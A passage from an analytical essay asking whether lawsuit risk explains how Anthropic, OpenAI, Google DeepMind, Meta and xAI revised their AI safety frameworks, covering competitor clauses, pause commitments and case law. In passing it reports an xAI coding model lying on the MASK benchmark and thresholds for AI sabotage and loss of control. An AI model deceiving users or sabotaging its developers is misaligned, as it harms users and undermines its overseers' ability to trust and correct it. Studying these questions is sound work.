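Google DeepMind added a category while OpenAI removed a similar one. Both companies face American tort law, so that law alone cannot explain the difference. Google can also pay very large damages, so if tort exposure were the main influence on frameworks, Google DeepMind should have been among the most reluctant to add a threshold that a plaintiff could cite.

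Numerical thresholds are a different kind of counterexample. METR found that xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, relied more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most developers. A benchmark score is easy to use in court because it is clearly above or below the threshold. But a threshold binds a company only if the company must act on it, and xAI says that it "may utilize" its thresholds. Anthropic's old autonomy threshold was stricter in this respect because a score of 50% required stronger safeguards. A developer can also set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, which would give plaintiffs nothing to cite in practice.

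Anthropic's own additions mostly require disclosure. Its sabotage threshold is low, applying when it is plausible that AI systems with access to sensitive assets could sharply increase the odds of a later catastrophe. Once the threshold is met, the company promises to describe its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to argue that its systems won't carry out such sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. The 2025 threshold for state weapons programmes also came with little detail, because Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protections that it had not yet defined.

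Regulation may restore some of what voluntary policies lose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This resembles the forward planning that Anthropic dropped from the RSP. A company that signed the code would still have to put such planning in writing, and an injured person could try to use that document in a lawsuit.

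### Suing over a threshold that no longer exists

Removing a threshold takes away a rule the developer could break, but it does not change the standard of care. A plaintiff can still argue that a reasonable developer would have had a threshold and acted on it.

Anthropic's earlier policy is an obvious place for a plaintiff to look for evidence that a precaution was feasible, since the company keeps old versions online. However, an abandoned rule is weaker evidence than one still in force, and Anthropic can cite the dated reasons in its changelog for many of the changes. A jury might accept that three-month test intervals led to rushed work, but it might be less receptive to a change made eight days before the rule would have applied.

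Other developers' frameworks could supply evidence of industry custom. Nine of the twelve in METR's survey had capability thresholds, so a company without any would stand out. But the thresholds differ too much to show where a reasonable company would set its own. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices with known threats, while one of Meta's scenarios involves a well-resourced group of highly skilled people. An expert witness would have to explain why the defendant should have chosen one level over another.

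Anthropic's industry recommendations might help a plaintiff because they describe what "a frontier developer should" do, and Anthropic is a frontier developer. If state-backed hackers stole a model and used it to shut down a power grid, the victims could show the jury that Anthropic had recommended protection against such hackers. The company would answer that it made the recommendation for the industry as a whole and had said it could not follow it alone. Under the reasoning in *Wright*, Anthropic's opinion would not set the legal standard in any case, but the company could no longer claim that it had not thought of the precaution.

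A plaintiff would still find it harder to win without the rule. Under version 2.2, a plaintiff could have proved a breach of the policy by showing that a model could do an entry-level researcher's job and that Anthropic had not written the affirmative case. Today the plaintiff would first have to persuade the jury that reasonable care required such a document. Either way, the plaintiff would also have to prove that writing it would have led the company to prevent the injury.

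A duty to pause is even harder to derive from the duty of reasonable care. Most developers have some safeguards against misuse, so a plaintiff can compare one company's with another's. To show that a reasonable company would have stopped training, the plaintiff would have to overcome evidence that competitors at the same level carried on. A developer that drops a pause commitment therefore gains more legal protection than one that drops a safeguard its rivals still use. But that protection has limited value, because a pause is meant to prevent disasters whose damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

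## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A developer can keep a pause commitment but make it depend on its rivals, so that it may lower its own safeguards if they proceed without any. If liability explains weakened commitments, we would expect clauses like this, because a company accused of carelessness can defend itself more easily if it did what the rest of its industry did. But competitor clauses have existed since the first safety frameworks, and most come with conditions that a defence lawyer would dislike.

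### Where the idea came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic published its first RSP, which METR had helped develop under its earlier name, ARC Evals. The post considers the case where cautious developers slow down and incautious ones don't. It suggests that a developer could keep building more capable models if it believed the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

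In return, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own "scaling is no longer safe". It would also have to describe the catastrophic risks, including those from its own systems, as immediate. It would not have to tell the public, but a plaintiff could seek the board papers in discovery.

This origin is evidence against a legal motive, because METR does not sell frontier models and so had little reason to protect itself from lawsuits over them. Some of the parties it was consulting at the time may have wanted flexibility for legal reasons, but a lawyer is unlikely to have asked for the admission.

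Holden Karnofsky helped METR with the post's framing and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he would now tone down the phrases "unacceptably high" and "immediate risk" because he thinks the wording reflected too much confidence that tests would clearly show when a model was dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position could not honestly make the admission METR had in mind. A defence lawyer would also want those phrases removed, but Karnofsky's reason does not depend on the possibility of a lawsuit.

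### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic's "extreme emergency" exception of 2023 was narrow. The company had in mind a case in which a clearly bad actor's recklessness threatened an imminent catastrophe and AI would help with the defence. It would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would probably not have qualified.

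In October 2024, Anthropic used a footnote to broaden the exception to any developer that had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because it would be adding little to the total risk. In September 2023, it had refused to count other companies' models when it measured the risk from its own.

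In the 2024 footnote, Anthropic no longer mentioned consulting governments first. It promised instead to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, "including ours", and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't have similar ones. That describes the 2024 footnote well but overstates the warning in the 2023 text.

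Version 3.0 moved the subject to an appendix with three scenarios. The first two apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon follow. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
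- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will meet or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- **General upleveling.** Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

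GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals lacked them. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will add to them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The table applies both policies to a model at the automated research threshold.

| Situation | October 2024 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Required safeguards, or stop | Strong argument for safety, or delay |
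| Every close rival is well protected | Required safeguards, or stop | Match or exceed rivals, or delay |
| One close rival is poorly protected | Required safeguards, unless Anthropic chooses to lower them | No required delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Required safeguards, or stop | No required delay |

The last two rows may matter most. The second scenario applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless competitor rules it out. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In that case it is now free to continue, whereas previously the strict rule would have stayed in place.

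This would also make a plaintiff's case harder to prove. Under the 2024 policy, a plaintiff could show that Anthropic had trained a model without the required safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to justify using the exception. Under the current policy, the plaintiff must first show that Anthropic had strong evidence about its rivals' safety work, much of which is private.

### The promise to match a better safeguard

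The general upleveling clause can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. In March 2026, GovAI added a discussion of the clause to its review, calling the clause valuable support for a "race to the top" and encouraging other companies to make similar commitments.

Suppose a rival starts requiring two employees to approve any copying of model weights, and the system costs $2 million a year. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this was much better than its own controls, and could match it for a similar price, it would have to make a significant effort to match it. It could still release its next model on schedule. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach, because Anthropic judges how strong the evidence is, how large the improvement is and how much effort is significant.

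The promise is nonetheless awkward for the defence. Plaintiffs often try to show that a precaution was feasible by pointing to a competitor that already used it. To keep this promise, Anthropic has to watch for such precautions and compare their costs with its own. If it studied the two-person system in March and decided against it, and a thief copied the weights in June, its March notes would be among the first documents the plaintiff requested.

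### OpenAI's conditions and looser versions elsewhere

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. OpenAI would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
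- publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The last condition offers limited reassurance, because a company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still be reckless. The condition on overall risk is stricter. OpenAI might argue that loosening its safeguards would add little danger if a rival's model already gave hackers everything they could get from OpenAI's, but it could hardly argue this if its own model were much better at hacking. OpenAI must also wait until a rival has released a system, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote could apply while a rival was still approaching a threshold.

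Google DeepMind put the same idea more loosely in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if another company had an equally capable one. Meta would then not have to invoke or announce an exception.

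### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have invoked such a clause. In July 2026, Anthropic still said that the kind of race it feared had not arisen. OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly any use of its clause, so it should be easy to spot. Recently, the company has instead delayed its own work to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework that contains the clause, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

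Anthropic's appendix became more relevant in November, when the company announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. That finding was based on expected future models, but the appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the first two scenarios could already apply. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if it were clearly alone or if all its close rivals were well protected. It looks unlikely to be alone, since several companies are near the frontier, and a single poorly protected close rival would rule out the other condition.

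### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

In court, a developer that lowered its safeguards to match its rivals' would argue that it had followed industry custom. It could make that argument without a competitor clause, since other companies' practices are evidence whether or not its framework mentions them. The clause only means that lowering the safeguards doesn't break the developer's own policy. The developer could also achieve this by amending the policy, but an amendment made under competitive pressure would look worse to a jury than a clause written two years earlier.

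Following industry custom is also an incomplete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a gale off New Jersey sank coal barges that two tugs were towing. The tugs' captains had missed the storm warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

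The facts of the case are also relevant to AI. Tug owners had no settled custom, since some had radios and others didn't. Hand reasoned that when some members of a trade think a device necessary, a court can find that they were right "and the others too slack". By that logic, a court could give more weight to the conduct of one careful AI developer than to that of several careless ones. A company that invoked its clause because of a reckless rival would still have to explain why it had not followed the careful one.

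A plaintiff could also quote Anthropic's industry recommendations as evidence that the whole industry had lagged. Anthropic would answer that a tug owner could buy a radio without waiting for anyone else, while Anthropic's strongest recommendations work only if every developer follows them. That reply is good for a long pause, which would be very expensive and might achieve little if one developer paused alone, but weak for cheap precautions such as disconnecting a test machine from the internet. Hand stressed that a reliable radio cost little.

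A competitor clause would protect AI developers far more from liability if courts held them to a professional standard, because plaintiffs could then make little use of *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows industry custom.

A developer with a careless rival might also dispute causation by arguing that the criminal would otherwise have used the rival's unguarded model and done the same damage. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its 2024 footnote when it described its added risk as small. But the defence depends on the facts of the particular attack, not on risk in general, and would fail if records showed that the criminal had tried the rival's model first without success.

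### Admitting a known danger

Invoking a clause can also create evidence of what the company knew. To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent had that state of mind. Under METR's proposal, the developer would tell its board that its own work was no longer safe and then continue. A record of that warning would be very useful to a plaintiff trying to prove conscious disregard.

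Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer lowers its safeguards and somebody is hurt. Without a clause, it has a 70% chance of losing $2 billion, for an expected loss of $1.4 billion. Invoking a clause cuts its chance of losing to 50%, but the admission raises the total damages to $3 billion, so the expected loss rises to $1.5 billion.

Anthropic's current policy contains a milder form of the same problem. If the company decides that the absolute risk across the industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision and describe its efforts to raise the alarm. If the report relies heavily on this argument, the board must also approve it, so the directors would know about the risk too. But the report could also help the company's defence, because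 a company that consulted its board and lobbied for regulation looks less indifferent to safety than one that quietly lowered its safeguards.

OpenAI's clause carries less risk of this kind. To invoke it, OpenAI would acknowledge an adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, so the company would not have to call its own models unsafe. The plaintiff would have to challenge that assessment, perhaps with messages from employees who had disagreed with it.

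These risks give a developer a reason to rewrite its framework before it needs the exception. Anthropic did so, though not necessarily because of these risks. GovAI points out that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on the footnote to escape it, the company would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. The threat of punitive damages would strengthen that incentive.

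### What a defence lawyer would have written

The table considers a lawyer whose only aim is to reduce tort exposure.

| Clause | What the lawyer would like | What the lawyer would cut | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Freedom to continue | The statement that scaling is no longer safe | Would not write it |
| Anthropic's emergency exception, 2023 | Little, since it would rarely apply | The public case for loosening | Would not write it |
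| Anthropic's footnote, 2024 | A broad trigger and "might decide" | Acknowledging risk from Anthropic's own systems | Would write half of it |
| Anthropic in the lead, 2026 | The duty ends when Anthropic's belief changes | A duty to delay when no rival has to | Would not write it |
| Competitors have strong safety measures, 2026 | One weak rival cancels the duty | The promise to delay | Might accept it |
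| General upleveling, 2026 | No required delay | Comparing costs with a better-protected rival | Would not write it |
| OpenAI's clause, 2025 | "May adjust" | All four conditions | Would write the first sentence |
| Google DeepMind's warning, 2025 | No fixed trigger or required admission | Little | Would write it |

The lawyer might accept the clause about well-protected competitors because it adds little to what the law already expects. If every comparable developer had strong safeguards and Anthropic did not, a plaintiff would have good evidence of negligence even if Anthropic had promised nothing. But the clause about being in the lead binds Anthropic when no rival is close enough to set an industry custom, which is where a company concerned only with lawsuits would want the most freedom.

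A lawyer trying to limit Anthropic's liability would value the reversed starting point most, since it leaves Anthropic with no broken promise to explain when a rival is careless or the evidence is unclear. But that lawyer would have had no reason to add a duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead, or a promise to copy better safeguards. Those additions seem more likely to come from people who wanted Anthropic to stay competitive and still expected it to use a lead for safety.

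## Competition, scientific uncertainty and other explanations

In its published reasons for the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic cited the difficulty of measuring risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could easily put in place alone, but not fear of lawsuits. Any of these reasons could lead a developer to loosen its commitments, as could fear of embarrassment over breaking a public promise, or laws unrelated to negligence. The best way to distinguish these causes from liability is to look for revisions that one of them would produce but liability would not.

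### Competition and the collective action argument

A developer that stops work to build safeguards loses ground to rivals that carry on. Anthropic presents this as a collective action problem in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so one company's restraint achieves little unless the others match it. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argues that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

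In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he doesn't see the AI race as a coordination problem, because some companies just behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expects that pausing alone in today's political climate would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money.

Karnofsky also claims that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Many people understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers once a model crossed the higher thresholds for weapons or automated research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have forced a pause. He felt "an enormous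 amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without having to pause.

Critics replied that the old policy was supposed to resist this pressure. A commenter called aysja argued that if a company is tempted to understate danger to avoid pausing, that is a reason to doubt it can govern itself. Dropping the commitment to pause makes the assessment easier but leaves Anthropic free to deploy a dangerous model. Another commenter compared the commitment to nuclear deterrence, which works only if a country's enemies believe it would retaliate even when retaliation no longer helped. A promise to pause could have influenced rivals only if they expected Anthropic to keep it even when pausing was difficult.

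Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake, not orders from executives. He also said a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted safety frameworks to push companies to build safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to spread knowledge about the risks.

Other people at Anthropic had described the policy differently. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 post by thezvi, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger says he was explaining what the text required, not promising that it would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic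 was right to abandon it, as long as people hold the company responsible for breaking its word.

Karnofsky and many of his critics agree that competition weakened the policy, and disagree mainly about whether that excuses Anthropic. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate the cost. A forecast is better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, but this one doesn't rule out liability as a second cause.

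The collective action argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models. One commenter complained that few people had mentioned how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain from a share sale. GovAI also objected that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and that it seemed to be doing less than its argument required. Anthropic has since called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). This makes its argument more credible, since governments could block Anthropic's deployments too.

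Unlike the liability explanation, the competition explanation predicts that some developers will keep a strict rule and break it. Gallagher describes such a case at xAI. The company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A company writing its framework to limit legal liability would be very unlikely to publish an exact limit a week before exceeding it.

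### No lawsuits in Karnofsky's account

In his long and candid post, Karnofsky does not mention lawyers or the risk of being sued among his reasons for the rewrite. The commenters mention liability only as a policy tool. Habryka, for example, says that direct liability for harms caused by AI, as in California's failed Senate Bill 1047, would have worked like a tax on AI development. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions legal compliance as a possible reason to redact parts of its Risk Reports, but not as a reason to change its commitments.

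This absence is weak evidence against a legal motive. A company that had loosened its promises to avoid lawsuits would be foolish to say that was the reason, because a plaintiff could quote it. Karnofsky was also giving his personal views and might not have known what Anthropic's lawyers advised.

Karnofsky, who was leading work on the policy, writes that he felt enormous pressure to find models safe, which would help a plaintiff's lawyer. He also writes that Anthropic should balance reducing risk against its business needs. A cautious lawyer would have wanted to cut both statements, so fear of litigation did not control everything that Anthropic's staff wrote about the rewrite.

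### Scientific uncertainty and the ASL-3 case

A developer can keep a promise to act at a threshold only if it can tell when a model has crossed that threshold. Often it can't, because evidence that fails to show a risk is low doesn't necessarily show that it is high.

Anthropic's models, for example, had begun to pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, but a model that answers biology questions does not necessarily enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. Anthropic therefore activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and looked for stronger evidence, including from an extensive trial in a physical laboratory.

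The results were still ambiguous in February 2026, partly because more powerful models were available by the time each study finished. Even a clear result would have described one of the company's older models.

In a hypothetical trial, 12% of beginners complete a set of laboratory tasks with a model's help and 8% complete them without it. If the trial is small, the true effect might be anything from no help to a tripling of the success rate. A company that had promised to act "if the model significantly helps beginners" would not know whether its promise applied. It would first have to decide whether to act unless it could show the model was safe, or only if it could show the model was dangerous.

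Before the rewrite, Anthropic admitted it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The company instead kept a list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Its public wording was therefore vaguer than its internal rule. The more likely reason for withholding the list is that publishing it would show would-be attackers which skills matter most. Fear of lawsuits is a poor explanation, since a plaintiff could demand the list in discovery.

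However, uncertainty doesn't necessarily call for looser commitments. A company could promise to apply its safeguards whenever it cannot show that the risk is low, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Aysja argued that if nobody can measure the danger, no developer can know that it is safe to continue, and that Anthropic had therefore drawn the wrong lesson by removing its red lines.

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could bear the burden of filtering conversations about weapons as a precaution, but that a pause would be far more burdensome. He expects the company to remain for a long time in the "grey zone" where it can prove neither safety nor danger, and he thinks outsiders would see a pause during that time as a false alarm. Scientific uncertainty therefore explains the loss of the pause commitment only together with the burden of pausing.

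If uncertainty were the main cause, the vaguest wording should concern the things that are hardest to measure. Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Karnofsky favours specific lists of safeguards where developers understand the problem fairly well, as they do at ASL-3, and broader arguments for more advanced systems. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also became more detailed in version 3.4. But uncertainty cannot explain why Anthropic replaced a 30-day minimum for keeping logs with "any necessary retention", because 30 days is easy to measure. Cost, privacy and liability are all better explanations for that change.

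### Security that nobody can yet build

A company may also withdraw a promise because it has found that it cannot keep it. Anthropic and Karnofsky quote a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from the national security community.

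This is good evidence that some safeguards are beyond any company's ability, but it does not quite match the promise that Anthropic gave up. GovAI equates the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's level 4, one step below SL5, and RAND's verdict on SL5 does not show that level 4 is impossible. Karnofsky's argument about level 4 is about speed. He thinks Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed programmes within about two years while also developing models at its usual pace. If he is right, Anthropic had to choose between security and speed, so competition is part of this explanation.

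Some outsiders had doubted the promise from the start. Habryka says he repeatedly told people that no AI company could withstand state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them. He recalls employees dismissing the point and telling him the company was on track. Karnofsky also had doubts, at least if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported ambitious goals anyway because he assumed companies would object to anything unachievable and that everyone would "figure something out" if time ran short.

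Feasibility also helps to explain the May 2025 amendment on insiders. According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower bar in mind, and the amendment adopted it. An engineer who knew that the stricter version was unachievable would have wanted the change even without concerns about legal liability.

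Money and effort matter even when a safeguard is possible. To make Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks, Karnofsky writes, researchers had to build filters, engineers had to fit them into products and keep them cheap, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". Otherwise, he warns, staff will follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, or turn against safety work altogether.

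If this explanation is right, a developer will lower an unachievable target to one it can reach, and may then state the new target precisely. Anthropic did roughly this with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky says that for each goal, the company asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it could be done. The October 2026 announcement that Anthropic had met its red-teaming goal early suggests at least one target was achievable. If liability were the main cause, Anthropic would have had little reason to replace vague standards for distant models with dated goals that a plaintiff could quote.

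### Embarrassment without a court

Breaking a public promise is embarrassing even if nobody sues. Karnofsky's original case for safety frameworks relied on this. He thought the commitments did not have to be unbreakable, because companies would work hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety. He still relies on embarrassment to make the Roadmap effective, along with annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews.

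Concern for reputation gives a company a reason to promise less, just as negligence law does. A developer that expects to break a commitment can avoid embarrassment by not making it. Reputation may even be the stronger influence, because a broken commitment can embarrass a company once somebody notices it, even without the injury that a lawsuit requires.

Suppose a developer breaks a commitment on 10% of occasions, journalists notice half the time, and each story costs it $20 million in lost business. The expected cost is $1 million per occasion, even if no model ever hurts anyone. In the earlier example of lawsuits over a 1% chance of harm, vague wording saved only $500,000. Both examples use invented figures, but they show how reputation could matter more than tort law to a company that rarely causes accidents.

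Vague wording can also help a company defend itself in public. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that it might not appear to have met them. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was clear. Although no court was involved, OpenAI disputed what it had promised, much as a defendant would.

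However, loosening a promise is also embarrassing. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of version 3.0, and The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline that the company had dialled back its safety commitments. A company that cared only about its image might have kept the pause commitment for as long as it required no sacrifice. Karnofsky wanted to drop the commitment sooner, partly because he thought that waiting until the last possible moment would encourage other developers to race. Thezvi gave Anthropic some credit for this, saying that abandoning a promise openly is more honest than silently breaking it later.

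Concern for reputation should have the most effect on promises the public knows about, while a lawyer would worry just as much about an obscure promise that applied to a likely accident. The pause commitment was famous, so either reputation or liability could explain its removal. The old 30-day rule for keeping logs was obscure, so Anthropic would have had little reputational reason to remove it.

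### Statutes, codes and false statements

New AI laws directly affect the wording of frameworks because they specify what a framework must contain. New York's RAISE Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leave most of the substance to the companies. Gallagher argues that this approach adds legal weight to whatever a company chooses to write. A developer then has a reason to write less, even if no one ever sues.

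The threatened penalties are small. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in Senate Bill 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, so $1 million was less than half an hour's revenue. But an official finding that a company had broken a safety law would damage its reputation, and courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, though it is unsettled whether they would do so under Senate Bill 53.

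Some vague wording may come from the European Union's code of practice rather than from concern about liability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the code's requirements that signatories adopt "appropriate" safety mitigations and "adequate" cybersecurity so that risks are "acceptable". A developer that copied this language would be using evaluative terms that a defence lawyer might also choose. METR (2025) has also published a sample framework, based mainly on the European code, that anyone may reuse. If several companies adopt similar phrases, they may be working from the same documents.

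The code can also be demanding. One commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that it lets signatories go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic had just dropped, although the developer still decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Voluntary promises can also become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have passed modest bills that mirror existing industry practice, while stricter bills have failed. A developer might therefore promise less to avoid setting a standard that lawmakers later impose. This motive makes most sense for a company that lags behind on safety. A company that already has strong safeguards and worries about cheaper rivals might welcome a law that requires everyone to adopt similar safeguards.

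Regulation may also explain why Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports, which seems strange for a company worried about lawsuits. GovAI notes that the reports' contents are broadly consistent with the quarterly risk reports required under Senate Bill 53 and the safety reports required under the European code. If Anthropic had to prepare much of this material for regulators anyway, publishing a version of it would add less legal risk than it first appears to.

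Laws against false statements create a different incentive. Consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving their customers, and securities law lets investors sue over false statements that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Neither requires a physical injury, and Anthropic's planned share sale makes securities law more relevant. Senate Bill 53 also bans false statements but, according to the committee's analysis, exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

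Truth is a good defence against a claim of deception, but it may not help much in a negligence case. If a company truthfully says it installed a filter on March 1, nobody can sue it for lying about the date. But someone injured in April could still argue that the filter was too weak, and use the statement to show what the company knew. Laws against deception therefore encourage companies to describe existing safeguards precisely and to be careful with predictions, while negligence law can discourage precision about both.

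Version 3 of the RSP resembles what a company concerned about deception law would write. Anthropic calls its future plans goals and expectations, while version 3.4 requires Risk Reports to describe safeguards the company had implemented by a particular date. A company that only wanted to be accurate would write the same way, so the wording does not prove a legal motive. But it fits a concern about false statements better than a concern about negligence.

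### Anthropic's two documents

On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It was the first major developer to release such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework would cover its legal duties, while the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of best practice that could go beyond the law or differ from it. The company still described the two documents that way on its voluntary commitments page in July 2026.

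| | Frontier Compliance Framework | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet Senate Bill 53 and other legal requirements | Set out Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| Published | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research |
| State penalty for a violation | Up to $1 million | None under Senate Bill 53 if the document is purely voluntary |
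| Possible use by a plaintiff | Yes | Yes |

Like Nathan Calvin, Gallagher considers the compliance framework weaker than the RSP. She sees the division between the two as a way to minimise binding commitments, because the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's explanation is also reasonable. Laws differ in their definitions, and a company that wants to experiment with its safety policy may not want every change to raise a legal compliance question.

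The split is still good evidence that legal consequences influence how Anthropic organises its commitments, but those consequences come mainly from regulators. Calling the RSP voluntary does not keep it out of a negligence case, so a company concerned only with tort law would have had more reason to commit to less in both documents, or to stop publishing the voluntary one.

Senate Bill 53 cannot have started the push for version 3.0, because Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025 and the legislature was still amending the bill that September. But the law may have affected the result. If Anthropic had adopted version 2.2 of the RSP as its legal framework, training a model without the promised safeguards could have violated state law as well as company policy. Because Anthropic wrote a separate document first, it could revise the RSP two months later without also changing what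 it had told California it would do.

The compliance framework also weakens one of the best examples for the liability explanation, the removal of cyberattacks from version 3.0. Anthropic had already included cyberattacks in the framework, which the state can enforce. A plaintiff could cite the framework to show that the company had foreseen the danger, although, if Gallagher is right, the plaintiff could not point to a specific safeguard in it that Anthropic had promised and failed to provide.

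## How other kinds of corporate promises changed with legal exposure

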